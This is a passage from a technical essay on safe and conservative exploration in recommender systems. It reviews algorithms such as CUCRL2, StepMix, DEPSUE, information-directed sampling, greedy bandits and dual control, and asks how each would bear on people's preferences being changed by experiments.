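Both sides start from s₁, so the right-hand side describes a history without any experiments, and tiring people out does not lower the standard the system has to meet.

### Testing a whole policy

An action can be harmless in its own round and still lead to a state from which the system can no longer meet the constraint. The paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, therefore tests whole policies. It works in episodes, which are stretches of rounds under a single policy, and begins each one as follows:

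1. It uses the data so far to build a set of plausible models of rewards and transitions.
2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward under the most favourable model in the set.
3. It evaluates that policy under the least favourable model.
4. It adds this pessimistic forecast to pessimistic estimates for all earlier episodes, and compares the total with what the constraint requires.
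5. If the total is high enough, it runs the new policy for the episode. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

Step 3 produces two numbers. One is the policy's long-run average reward, g. The other is its *span*, sp(h), the largest difference that the starting state can make to total reward. In the example of the tired user, the default's span is 1.0 if one trial leaves people as tired as they can get. A policy earns at least g·t − sp(h) over t rounds, whatever state it starts in. In slightly simplified form, the test is

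Σ [T_j (g_j − (1 − α) g_b) − sp(h_j)] − sp(h_b) ≥ 0,

where T_j is the length of episode j, the subscript b marks the baseline, and the sum includes the proposed episode. (The paper prints the terms for past episodes without the factor 1 − α, but its proof needs it.)

The test subtracts a span for default episodes too. In the example, a default episode of T rounds adds 0.05T − 1.0 to the estimated budget, so the estimate rises only if the episode lasts more than 20 rounds.

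An episode's length isn't known in advance, so the algorithm lets each one run at most one round longer than the last. This limits the damage a bad policy can do before the next test. The algorithm also assumes the company has used the baseline long enough to know its average and span.

### What the constraint costs, and what it assumes

CUCRL2's regret grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, like that of UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. But the number of default rounds can also grow with √T, whereas Conservative UCB needs an almost fixed number. Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per round, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. Over 100 runs of 70,000 rounds, CUCRL2 met the constraint at every value of α tested. UCRL2 often broke it early, especially when α was small.

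The proof relies on *ergodicity*, which means that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. A warehouse has a similar property because it can always restock. For people, ergodicity would mean that everyone whose preferences change eventually changes back, whatever the system shows them. The malleable people in the ten-round example never change back, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

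Slow recovery can also raise the bound on default rounds, which includes a term proportional to (D + Υ)²/(αg_b)². Υ is the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, and D is the longest average time if the system uses the fastest policy for each pair of states. If preferences took ten times as long to drift back, this term could grow a hundredfold. The bound assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, whereas UCRL2 assumes only that some policy can do so for each pair. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration requires the stronger assumption.

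The problem is easier if every episode has the same length and starting state, as when each episode serves a new customer. A change in one customer then has no effect on the next, and the number of default episodes grows only logarithmically. But the budget still depends on the total reward across customers, so good results with some can offset bad results with others.

### A limit that holds in every episode

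*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward of every episode to be at least a threshold γ, with high probability. The system can't save up a budget, because a high reward in one episode doesn't permit an expected reward below γ in a later one. If an episode is one person's whole time with a recommender, the limit applies to each person's expected reward.

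The StepMix algorithm limits experiments within each episode. It combines a safe baseline with an optimistic policy, which it would follow if there were no constraint. Each candidate policy follows the baseline for the first h rounds and the optimistic policy after that. StepMix makes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate's reward and, among the candidates whose estimates meet the threshold, picks the one with the smallest h. To use up the remaining allowance, it mixes this candidate at random with the slightly riskier one that switches a round earlier.

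Suppose an episode has ten rounds, the default yields 0.5 in each, and γ, the minimum total the system must guarantee, is 4.5. If the optimistic policy might yield nothing, the system can experiment in one round, because nine default rounds guarantee 4.5 and eight guarantee only 4.0. The first experiments therefore take place in the last round, so the system can use the results on later people but has no time to use them on the same person. If an experiment changes someone's preferences, they leave with the change, and the episode has no later rewards that could reflect it.

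For K episodes of H rounds, with S states and A actions, regret is on the order of

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ),

ignoring logarithms. Here Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and κ is the loss that the constraint allows per episode. The first term is the best possible even without a constraint. Li and colleagues say that the added cost is within a constant factor of the minimum for a cumulative constraint, where 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) takes the place of 1/κ². The ratio of those two expressions is 1 + Δ₀/κ, however, so if the allowed loss is a tenth of the possible gain, it is 11. Strict protection can be expensive when the allowance is small.

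A second algorithm, EpsMix, randomly chooses either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. In the example above, one person in ten could get ten experimental rounds, possibly with no reward, and the expected reward before the random choice would still be 4.5. In small simulations with five states and three rounds per episode, both algorithms met the constraint, and EpsMix learned slightly faster. StepMix protects people better because it doesn't concentrate the experiments on a few of them.

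Even StepMix protects only an expected value. The model starts every episode in the same state, so it treats a person with unusual tastes as typical, and that person may do much worse than γ.

### A budget that counts changes in preferences

All these budgets count reward, so an experiment that makes people easier to please adds to them. Protecting people's preferences requires a budget that shrinks when an experiment changes those preferences. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an algorithm with such a budget, so we can only reason about how one would behave.

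Let u_t be a person's preferences in round t, and b_t the preferences they would have had by then under the baseline. One way to measure the difference is to take a fixed panel of items and compare how the person values each item x under the two sets of preferences:

d_t = average over the panel of |xᵀu_t − xᵀb_t|.

The system must then keep d_t below a limit B for each person in every round. If someone would have taken up running anyway, that change adds nothing to d_t. Carroll and colleagues' safe-shift penalty covers only the items a person picked, so a fixed panel can also detect changes that the penalty misses. In the example where a person moves from 130° to 150° on the circle, their valuation of an item at 40° would fall from 0 to −0.34.

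This budget doesn't grow when the system follows the default, so ten default rounds don't make it more acceptable to change someone in the eleventh. One person's unused budget also can't be used to change someone else. The limit applies to the current difference, not to a running total. A permanent change would add to a running total every round, so eventually even the default would break the constraint.

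It is hard to decide how much to deduct from the budget for a preference change, because the amount depends on the dynamics that the trial would reveal. Even after the trial, the system can only estimate the amount, because u_t is hidden and b_t never happens. With a reward budget, the system also doesn't know in advance what a trial will earn, but it knows that the reward can't be less than zero, and it sees the reward afterwards.

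Suppose the panel in the ten-round example contains only the immersive item. A malleable person's valuation of it rises from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 0.6, and nobody else's valuation changes. The table shows four possible charges for the first trial when B is 0.2.

| Basis for the charge | Charge | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| System's guess that 5 per cent of people are malleable | 0.03 | Yes |
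| True share of 30 per cent | 0.18 | Yes |
| Upper estimate from 100 volunteers, 30 of whom changed | 0.23 | No |
| Worst case | 0.60 | No |

Because the first two charges are averages, a trial can pass both even if it takes three people in ten to three times the limit. Optimisation will also tend to select trials whose effects the system underestimates.

### Three ways to price the first experiments

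Under *worst-case estimation*, the system counts each untested action against the budget B as the largest change that any plausible dynamics would allow. This never underestimates the change as long as the true dynamics are among those considered. But if the worst case exceeds B, the system never tries the action, so it never learns more about it and never lowers the estimate. A reward budget avoids this deadlock because rounds of default behavior add to the budget until it eventually allows a trial.

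The deadlock is an instance of a general problem that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the system has no way to know which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without some further assumption. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), some earlier methods that don't use outside help assume that the system knows a strictly safe policy, restarts periodically and observes the safety cost of its actions. A platform may have a safe policy, but it can't reset people or observe d_t directly.

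Plaut and colleagues let the system ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer. But when n numbers describe a situation, their bound on total regret over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, the bound on average regret falls only by about half over a million rounds, ignoring constants. The mentor must also know which actions are safe, and an editor serving as the mentor may not know how an absorbing serial will affect a particular viewer.

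*A cap on probes per person* requires no knowledge of the dynamics. Health researchers already limit how often their apps intervene. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) warns that repeated notifications make people less responsive, and recommends sending no more than the intended effect requires. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) examines such a limit in HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with mild high blood pressure to move more. To reduce the burden on users, its designers aimed for an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when a person had been sitting still.

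The app doesn't know in advance how many such times will occur in a four-hour block, so an algorithm has to set the probability of sending a message as the block goes on. If the app knew there would be 20, it could send a message at each with a probability of 2.5 per cent, for an average of half a message per block. Meng and colleagues found that the algorithm met this target on average across 82 participants, but not for each one. To protect each person, a platform would need a counter that blocks further probes once that person reaches the cap.

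However, a cap treats all probes alike, so in the ten-round example, a cap of one still allows the single trial that changes malleable people. Someone also has to decide what counts as a probe, since a system can learn from actions that are slightly rewarding in themselves. Counting every departure from the baseline would be simpler.

*Prices from volunteers* are measured rather than guessed, and could be set separately for groups that respond differently. But volunteers may be unrepresentative, some changes are too harmful to test, and rare effects are easy to miss. If none of 100 volunteers changes, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, or 30,000 people in a million.

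A cap is the only one of these safeguards that a system can apply correctly from the first day. Volunteer data could then determine which kinds of trial are mild enough to allow under the cap. The system would assume the worst case for anything volunteers haven't tried, which would usually amount to a ban.

### Introducing new items in a few deployments

Recommenders constantly add new items, and past records don't show how people respond to them. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) proposes introducing such items through a few successive policies, each trained between deployments.

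The basic method, Safe OPG, trains a policy on half of the records and checks it on the other half. To estimate the new policy's reward, it reweights each recorded reward by how much more or less often the new policy would make the same choice, then subtracts a margin for error. The estimate must exceed a threshold C, set in the experiments at 95 per cent of the existing recommender's reward. New items don't appear in the records, so showing them adds nothing to the estimate. The policy can show new items and still pass the check only if it does better with familiar ones, and in practice it showed very few new items.

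The full method, DEPSUE, carries any surplus forward. If the existing recommender's reward is 1 and the first new policy earns 1.05, that policy exceeds the threshold C of 0.95 by 0.10, so the second policy needs a pessimistic estimate of only 0.85. At each deployment, the method is designed to keep the average reward to date above C with high probability. This is again a cumulative budget, so people who arrive during a later deployment can get less than C.

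Kiyohara and colleagues tested DEPSUE on simulated users based on a million film ratings, with 800 familiar films and 200 new ones. They ran it 30 times with each of seven existing recommenders. With one or two deployments, it never fell below the threshold. With five, it fell below the threshold in 5 of 210 runs, although the researchers write in the main text that it always met the constraint. Its lowest reward was 93.6 per cent of the existing recommender's. Ordinary training on the records gave as little as 68.4 per cent.

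A second test used labelled Wikipedia documents in place of users, with 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones. Each cell gives the reward relative to the existing recommender, the share of recommendations that were new items, and the number of runs out of 30 that broke the constraint.

| Method | Poor existing recommender | Medium | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new items 5% of the time | 0.992, 5.0%, 0 | 0.984, 5.0%, 0 | 0.978, 5.0%, 0 |
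| DEPSUE, one deployment | 1.094, 9.1%, 0 | 1.099, 3.2%, 0 | 1.038, 1.1%, 0 |
| DEPSUE, two deployments | 1.057, 10.0%, 0 | 1.087, 3.6%, 0 | 1.030, 1.1%, 0 |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 1.032, 10.8%, 0 | 1.010, 6.7%, 0 | 0.968, 2.4%, 2 |

DEPSUE did best where the existing recommender was poor. Where the recommender was already near-optimal, showing random new items 5 per cent of the time beat five deployments of DEPSUE on all three measures. Established platforms may well be closer to the near-optimal case.

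The study uses a bandit model, which assumes that recommendations have no lasting effect on users, so its safety guarantee doesn't cover changes in their preferences. Deploying only a few policies could still limit experiments on individuals, because the system can't retrain on what it learns about someone until the next deployment. But this helps only if the deployed policy ignores each person's recent responses. Otherwise, a platform could deploy a single fixed policy that shows everyone the immersive item once, then uses each person's response to choose what to show next.

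## Learning only from ordinary use: greedy algorithms against information-directed sampling

Budgets and caps limit how much a system can experiment on people. A stricter rule would forbid it from choosing any action to gain information, but let it learn from whatever happens in ordinary use. A *greedy algorithm* follows this rule by always taking the action that looks best on current estimates, then updating those estimates with the result. Greedy systems also usually cost less to build than systems that explore.

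In some problems, a greedy system learns nearly as much as one that experiments, but in others it settles on a mistake and never detects it. Comparing it with an algorithm that deliberately seeks information is the easiest way to see how large the loss can be.

### A price for each bit of information

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose an algorithm that weighs what a choice loses now against what it teaches. *Information-directed sampling* assigns each action a probability and then draws one at random. In every round, it sets the probabilities π to minimise

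Δ(π)² / g(π).

Δ(π) is the expected regret in this round under the system's posterior. g(π) is the expected information gain about which action is best. It equals the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If 16 actions are equally likely to be the best, the entropy is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers could identify the right one. The ratio is therefore squared regret per bit, and an action that loses a lot of reward can still be chosen if it is informative enough.

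The square comes from the way regret adds up. In any round, expected regret equals the square root of the ratio times the information gained. The system can't gain more information in total than its initial entropy H, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits expected regret over T rounds to

√(Ψ H T),

where Ψ is the average ratio. Keeping the ratio small in each round keeps this bound small. The system needs to look only one observation ahead, so it avoids the calculation over all future posteriors that makes Bayes-adaptive planning impractical.

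Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy compare it with a variant that counts information about everything unknown. Suppose a shop can display all its products at once, and this is the best display whatever the customer likes. The variant may remove the customer's favourite product to find out which one they like second best. Information-directed sampling leaves the full display up, because knowing the second favourite would not change what the shop should do.

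However, information-directed sampling will take an action known not to be the best if the result identifies the best one. A recommender built this way might show someone an item that is nobody's favourite, purely as a probe, because people's reactions to it reveal what they prefer.

### One favourite among sixteen

Russo and Van Roy show the speed of this approach with a *sparse linear* problem, in which only one of d features matters. For example, in recommendations, suppose a viewer loves one of 16 genres and gets nothing from the rest. The reward from a slate is the share of it in the loved genre, so a slate of a single genre yields 1 or 0, and an even mix of eight yields 1/8 or 0. Before the system has learned anything, both slates have an expected reward of 1/16.

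Information-directed sampling first shows eight of the sixteen genres, and the reward shows whether the favourite is among them. It then shows four of the remaining eight, then two of four, then one of two, and identifies the favourite after exactly four rounds. Because the two possible results are equally likely in each round, each round yields one bit of information, the most a two-valued result can give.

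UCB is much slower because it chooses only from slates that could turn out to be the best, and the best slate always consists of one genre. A single-genre slate yields about 0.34 bits of information in the first round, and each failure rules out one genre. Russo and Van Roy give the worst case as d samples, or 16 here, but 15 are enough to identify the favourite because only one genre is left after 15 failures. The average is about 8.4 samples.

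This comparison doesn't yet show how much a ban on seeking information reduces reward. All slates of remaining candidates have the same expected reward, so a greedy algorithm could also halve the list. A second version of the example adds an option that always yields 1/2, such as a general-interest feed. A greedy algorithm compares 1/2 with 1/16, chooses the general feed, learns nothing from it and makes the same choice forever.

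| Method | First slate | Rounds needed to identify the favourite | Expected reward lost over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | Eight genres | 4 | 3.1 |
| UCB | One genre | 8.4 on average, 15 at most | 7.5 |
| Greedy | General feed | Never identifies it | 50 |

Information-directed sampling earns less than the greedy algorithm at first, but its expected total is higher by the seventh round. The greedy algorithm keeps losing 0.5 per round. Its user model is no better at the end than at the beginning, with all 16 genres still equally likely.

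Some informative choices don't require giving up any immediate benefit. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop offers several products at a time to a customer whose type it doesn't know. Offering products for different types reveals the customer's type faster than offering several for the same type, and it also gives the customer the best chance of finding something they like. A greedy algorithm would choose the varied selection for that second reason, so the ban would do no harm here.

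### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* lies between these extremes. It picks each action with the probability that the action is best, according to the current posterior. A system can do this by drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. It sometimes takes actions that look worse than the alternatives, which a greedy algorithm never does. But it does not calculate what an action will reveal, as information-directed sampling does, and it never takes an action that has no chance of being best. In the 16-genre problem, it tests one genre at a time and gets the same results as UCB.

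The three methods also treat the immersive item from the ten-round example differently. Suppose each method models the item as worth 0.9 per round to malleable people from the first showing, and everything else stays the same, including the 0.3 probability that someone is malleable.

Showing the usual item has an expected regret of 0.12 and gives no information, so its ratio of squared regret to information is infinite. Showing the immersive item has an expected regret of 0.14 and gives 0.88 bits. No mixture of the two has a lower ratio than the immersive item alone, so information-directed sampling shows it to everyone in the first round. Thompson sampling shows it in each round to 30 per cent of the people who have not yet seen it, so 97 per cent have seen it by the end of the tenth round. Thompson sampling therefore mostly postpones the trial, as a budget on lost reward does.

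The greedy algorithm never shows the immersive item because its expected reward is 0.48, compared with 0.5 for the usual item. If the estimated probability of malleability were above one third, the algorithm would immediately show the immersive item to everyone for the reward alone, and the same people would change as in a deliberate experiment.

Information-directed sampling also bases its choice on the posterior, regardless of how many rounds are left, because Russo and Van Roy designed it for long horizons. It would run the trial even in a person's last round, when it is too late to use the result with that person. A Bayes-adaptive planner would already have stopped with two rounds left.

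### When people differ enough

Greedy learning does better when a system's users differ from one another, because choosing what looks best for one person then provides information that helps it choose for others. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, work out how much variation is enough for greedy learning to work well. In their model, a new person arrives each round with a list of features X. The reward from option i is Xᵀβ_i plus noise, where each option has its own unknown weights β_i. The greedy algorithm estimates the weights by ordinary regression and gives each person the option with the highest predicted reward.

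Their condition, *covariate diversity*, requires a number λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the people on one side of a dividing line. If u is the difference between the estimated weights of two options, these are the people who get the first option. λ_min measures how much their features vary in the direction where they vary least, as in the linear model of changing tastes. The condition therefore requires that, wherever the line falls under the system's estimates, the features of the people on each side vary in every direction.

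Suppose a service has two equally common types of user, evening viewers with X = 1 and morning viewers with X = −1. Item A has a true weight of 0.5, so it pleases evening viewers by 0.5 and displeases morning viewers by the same amount. Item B has a true weight of −0.5 and does the reverse. If misleading early ratings cause the system to show A to morning viewers and B to evening viewers, both groups will dislike what they get. The system then uses their ratings to correct its estimates of both weights, and swaps the items. It doesn't need to experiment, because whenever the two estimates differ, it shows A to one type and B to the other. The condition holds here with λ₀ = 1/2.

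This works because the model can't represent an item that everyone likes or dislikes. To allow for general appeal, a designer would add an *intercept*, a feature equal to 1 for everybody. The two types become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the condition fails. A few unlucky ratings can now make A look worse than B for both types, after which nobody sees A and its estimate never improves. Even if evening viewers still see A, their ratings can't separate its general appeal from its special appeal to them. Most real items have some general appeal, so leaving out the intercept is a serious restriction.

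Bastani and colleagues prove that greedy regret grows only as log T over T people when there are two options, covariate diversity holds, features are bounded, and not too many people are nearly indifferent between the options. No algorithm's regret can grow more slowly. The proof shows that λ_min for each option's data very probably grows at least as fast as λ₀t/4, which is enough for the estimated weights to converge. The bound contains a factor of 1/λ₀², so a population that only just satisfies covariate diversity may take a long time to learn from.

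When the condition fails or there are more than two options, the greedy algorithm still succeeds with some probability. Bastani and colleagues' lower bound on that probability is higher with less noise, fewer options and more initial data.

### Greedy-First: explore only when the data run short

A company usually won't know whether its users are diverse enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose *Greedy-First*, an algorithm that begins without exploration and checks whether it is learning:

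1. It runs the greedy algorithm for an initial period of t₀ rounds.
2. After each later round t, it computes λ_min for the data on each option.
3. If any of these values is below λ₀t/4, it switches permanently to an algorithm that forces trials of every option.

The company can estimate λ₀ from the initial period. The check uses only the features of the people who received each option, not their responses. Greedy-First achieves regret of order log T without covariate diversity. If there are two options and covariate diversity holds, it very probably never explores.

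Bastani and colleagues tested Greedy-First on 1,000 simulated problems in each of four settings, with two options and 10,000 people per problem. In two settings, the features satisfied covariate diversity. The greedy algorithm had the lowest regret there, and Greedy-First matched it without ever switching to deliberate exploration. In the other two, they added an intercept, which violates covariate diversity. The greedy algorithm got stuck in some of these problems, and its average regret was high. Greedy-First had lower regret than any algorithm it was compared with, and it switched in only 69 problems in one setting and 139 in the other, so it avoided deliberate exploration in at least 86 per cent of problems in each.

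The test could also serve as an alarm that pauses the system until someone decides what to do. As Bastani and colleagues point out, a company could drop an option that has too little varied data instead of assigning people to it at random. For a system that may change people's preferences, such a pause is much safer than switching automatically to exploring, which means experimenting on people. Under Greedy-First, an option that is worse than the others for everybody will always trigger that switch, because the greedy algorithm will stop using the option and its data will run short.

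Bastani and colleagues replayed the records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and had each algorithm choose a low, medium or high dose. Very few patients needed the high dose. The greedy algorithm never chose it, so it would have underdosed those patients, yet it had the lowest regret over the patients available. Greedy-First detected the lack of data and switched to exploring, which raised its regret. With more patients, the algorithms that explored would eventually have had lower regret than the greedy one.

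Bastani and colleagues also cite a study by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. This is strong evidence that many algorithms explore more than they need to. But the records in such datasets can't change in response to what an algorithm does, so the results don't show how an algorithm affects preferences.

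### Small random differences, and fairness to the person in front of you

Covariate diversity is a demanding condition because each of the two options must look best for a fair share of people, whatever the algorithm's estimates are. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows that small random differences can be enough. In its model, an adversary tries to mislead the algorithm by choosing the features of every option in every round. The model then adds a little random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each feature. This method, called *smoothed analysis*, tests whether an algorithm's worst cases persist when its inputs are slightly disturbed.

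If one set of d weights determines the rewards of all options, the greedy algorithm needs no initial data, and its regret over T rounds is at most on the order of

√(Td)/σ²,

ignoring logarithms. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Halving the noise multiplies the bound by four, so the guarantee weakens quickly as rounds become more alike.

If each option has its own weights, the algorithm needs some initial data on every option, though the amount does not depend on T. Kannan and colleagues construct simple cases in which a greedy algorithm with too little initial data has a constant probability of losing reward in proportion to T. Somebody must supply the initial data, perhaps from past records or volunteers, so learning from ordinary use does not entirely remove the need for experiments.

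Kannan and colleagues study greedy algorithms partly out of concern for fairness, because exploring can mean knowingly giving one person a worse option to benefit later ones. In a medical trial, that might be a drug that seems inferior on the evidence so far. In a parole system, it might mean releasing someone who is predicted to be likely to commit a violent crime, to learn whether the prediction was right.

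They also give the main argument for exploration. A system that never explores can fail to learn, and this too can be unfair. Predictive policing software, for example, learns about crime only where it sends officers. If early data exaggerate crime in one neighbourhood, the software may keep sending officers there and never gather the data that would correct the error.

The fairness argument is strongest when some people bear the burden of an experiment and others benefit. In the ten-round example, the system uses the result of each trial to choose what the same person sees next, so nobody bears a burden for someone else's benefit. The objection to that trial is that it changes three people in ten without their agreement, and a rule about fairness between people doesn't address that objection.

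In *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger result than Kannan and colleagues, but for a narrower model. In their model, one set of weights applies to all options, the features come from a fixed distribution with noise added, and the algorithm updates its estimates in small batches. They prove that the greedy algorithm's regret, averaged over the problems that the system initially considers possible, matches that of any other algorithm up to logarithmic factors. This holds because the noise makes the greedy algorithm's data varied enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm, with the number of rounds scaled down. After enough rounds, the greedy algorithm therefore has at least as much information as an algorithm that experiments deliberately would have had after fewer rounds.

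This means that in a varied population, the only drawback of a ban on exploration for a company may be some delay. Even under the ban, the system learns how users respond, though more slowly, and can use that knowledge in the same way.

### Exactly when greedy learning fails

Diversity is sufficient for greedy learning to succeed. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) look for a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. They assume that the true reward function is one of a finite list of possibilities. The greedy algorithm succeeds if its average regret falls towards zero whatever the initial data, and fails if its expected regret grows in proportion to time for some initial data.

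Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm succeeds if the true function f* has no *decoy* and fails if it has one. A decoy is another function on the list whose best action is not the best under f* but gives the same reward under both functions. A system that believes the decoy will keep taking that action, and the rewards will keep confirming its belief.

A greedy algorithm succeeds, for example, when there are two items, A and B, whose average rewards are known to add up to a fixed total, say 1. If the system shows A and finds that it yields 0.4, then B must yield 0.6. There is no decoy, because no possible reward function makes A the best item while giving it a reward of 0.4.

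Decoys are common when rewards depend on several features at once. Suppose comedy adds 0.75 to a viewer's rating of a film and drama subtracts 0.75, while a long running time adds 0.25 and a short one subtracts 0.25. A decoy has weights of only 0.25 for comedy and −0.25 for a long running time.

| | Long comedy | Short comedy | Long drama | Short drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
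| Decoy | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

If noisy early ratings make the decoy fit best, the system will show short comedies, which yield 0.5, as the decoy predicts. It may then never return to long comedies, which the viewer would enjoy twice as much. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all linear problems of this kind have decoys when users don't differ. Their proof guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, so it may be very small.

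When users differ, whether greedy learning succeeds depends on how the system generalises. With linear rewards, sufficiently diverse features rule out decoys. But if the system assumes only that similar people respond similarly to similar items, almost every problem has a decoy, because the system can learn little about one group from the ratings of a very different group. Greedy learning seems to need both varied people and a simple rule that connects their responses. Slivkins and colleagues add that the greedy algorithm succeeds only on problems so easy that any reasonable algorithm would too.

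The immersive item also creates a decoy: the hypothesis that a malleable person is not malleable. Under this hypothesis, the usual item is the best choice, and its predicted reward of 0.5 is correct. A greedy system that believes the hypothesis therefore never finds out that it is wrong. This is a failure in terms of reward, but it leaves the person's preferences unchanged.

### People who see the same thing again and again

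Most of these theorems assume that the rule linking people to rewards stays fixed, but the comics experiment gave some evidence that ratings depend on what people have already seen. The theorems also mostly describe a stream of new people, whose diversity helps show who likes an item when they see it, but not how one person responds to the tenth showing. If the system serves a single person whose features never change, covariate diversity fails completely whenever there is more than one feature. Features such as the time of day add some variety, but the system can use it only to learn how mornings differ from evenings, not how repetition affects the person's response.

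Bastani and colleagues' theorem would not apply if a designer added the number of past showings to the list of features, because the theorem requires features that arrive independently of the system's choices, and the system determines this number. A greedy recommender shows A repeatedly only to people who seem to like it, so no one can learn from the data whether repetition would win over the others or irritate them.

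Kannan and colleagues' theorem is more flexible here. Its adversary may choose features after seeing everything that has happened so far, so the features could include what a person has already been shown. But the theorem requires independent random noise in every feature, and a platform's own count of past showings has none. It also measures regret against the best choice for the person as they are in that round, so a system that changes what someone enjoys and then serves the new taste well incurs no regret for the change.

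Even purely greedy choices can change people, as the myopic recommender's did in the 2022 simulations. They can also shift someone's tastes until the system's mistaken ranking of items becomes correct. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of biased assimilation, suppose items A and B are at right angles, and someone's taste is 60° from A and 30° from B. They prefer B, with an affinity of 0.87 compared with 0.5 for A. An unlucky early rating makes B look worse, so the greedy recommender keeps showing A. If the rate of change η is 0.1, their taste is closer to A than to B after six rounds. After 20 rounds, their affinity is 0.97 for A and 0.25 for B.

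If tastes were fixed, a trial of B could expose this mistake at any time. Here, a later trial would seem to show that the recommender had been right all along, because by then the person would have changed to fit the user model. Greedy-First could detect the shortage of data on B, but its forced trials would start too late to recover the original preference.

Slivkins and colleagues extend their result to one setting with changing states. The system serves a series of separate episodes and chooses a whole policy for each. Their greedy algorithm finds the model that best fits past episodes, then follows the best policy under that model. If one person's ten rounds make up an episode and the estimated malleable share is 30 per cent, the best policy, worth 5.88, is to show the immersive item once and then choose. The algorithm will therefore probe every new person, even though it chooses greedily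 between policies.

If the algorithm instead estimates from early data that only 5 per cent of people are malleable, its estimate is below the 5.6 per cent at which the trial becomes worthwhile. It then shows everyone the usual item and never receives the data that would correct the estimate. A small difference in an early estimate therefore determines whether people face the trial, even though the algorithm is equally greedy in both cases. To prevent probing, a ban on exploration has to cover how a system plans within one person's history as well as how it chooses between policies.

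## Planning without counting on future learning: three controllers compared

A system that plans several rounds ahead for one person has a reason to probe them if its plan accounts for what it will learn along the way. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, has studied this since around 1960. Feldbaum observed then that a controller acting on an uncertain process must both direct the process towards a goal and disturb it to learn how it responds (recounted in Corva, 2026, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*). Feldbaum called this *dual control*. A controller that only directs the process learns passively.

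### One unknown effect

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compare controllers on a problem with a single variable:

x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + noise.

The controller chooses the action u to bring the state x to zero. The value of a is known, but b, the effect of the action, is not. The controller's posterior for b is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To apply this to a person, let x be the gap between their interest in a topic and the level a platform is aiming for, u the strength of a push, and b how strongly the person responds.

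The *certainty-equivalent* controller treats the estimate μ as the true effect. The *cautious* controller minimises the expected cost over all the values that b might have. If U is the cost of acting, their actions are

certainty-equivalent: u = −aμx / (U + μ²)
cautious: u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²).

Suppose the state is 1, the estimated effect is 1, there is no penalty for acting, and a = 1. The certainty-equivalent controller chooses an action of −1, however uncertain the estimate is. The cautious controller chooses −0.5 if the estimate's variance is 1 and −0.1 if the variance is 9.

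The difference comes from the expected squared distance to the target after one round, which is (1 + u)² + σ²u² if we leave out noise. The first term is the squared gap that would remain if the estimate were right, and the second is the risk from the estimate being wrong. With a variance of 1, an action of −1 gives an expected squared distance of 1, the same as doing nothing, while an action of −0.5 gives 0.5.

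A *dual* controller also accounts for how the result of this action will improve the next one. In the last round there is no next action, so the cautious choice is optimal. Even with two rounds left, the calculation has no exact formula, and Klenske and Hennig estimate the answer by random sampling. For a variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1, the best first action, calculated numerically, is about −0.2, twice the size of the cautious one.

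| Controller | First action | Expected squared distance after one round, without noise | Variance of the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Cautious | −0.1 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Dual, two rounds left | −0.2 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −1 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

In the first round, the dual controller's expected result is no better than if it had left the state alone. Its action is a probe, worth taking only for the information it provides. Compared with the cautious action, the probe does 0.1 worse in the first round and about 0.24 better in the second.

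The certainty-equivalent controller gives no weight to learning, but it learns far more than the dual controller as a side effect of pushing five times as hard. A rule that only forbade a system to value information would permit this controller, so a designer who wants to protect people should also require caution about uncertain effects.

### When caution stops learning

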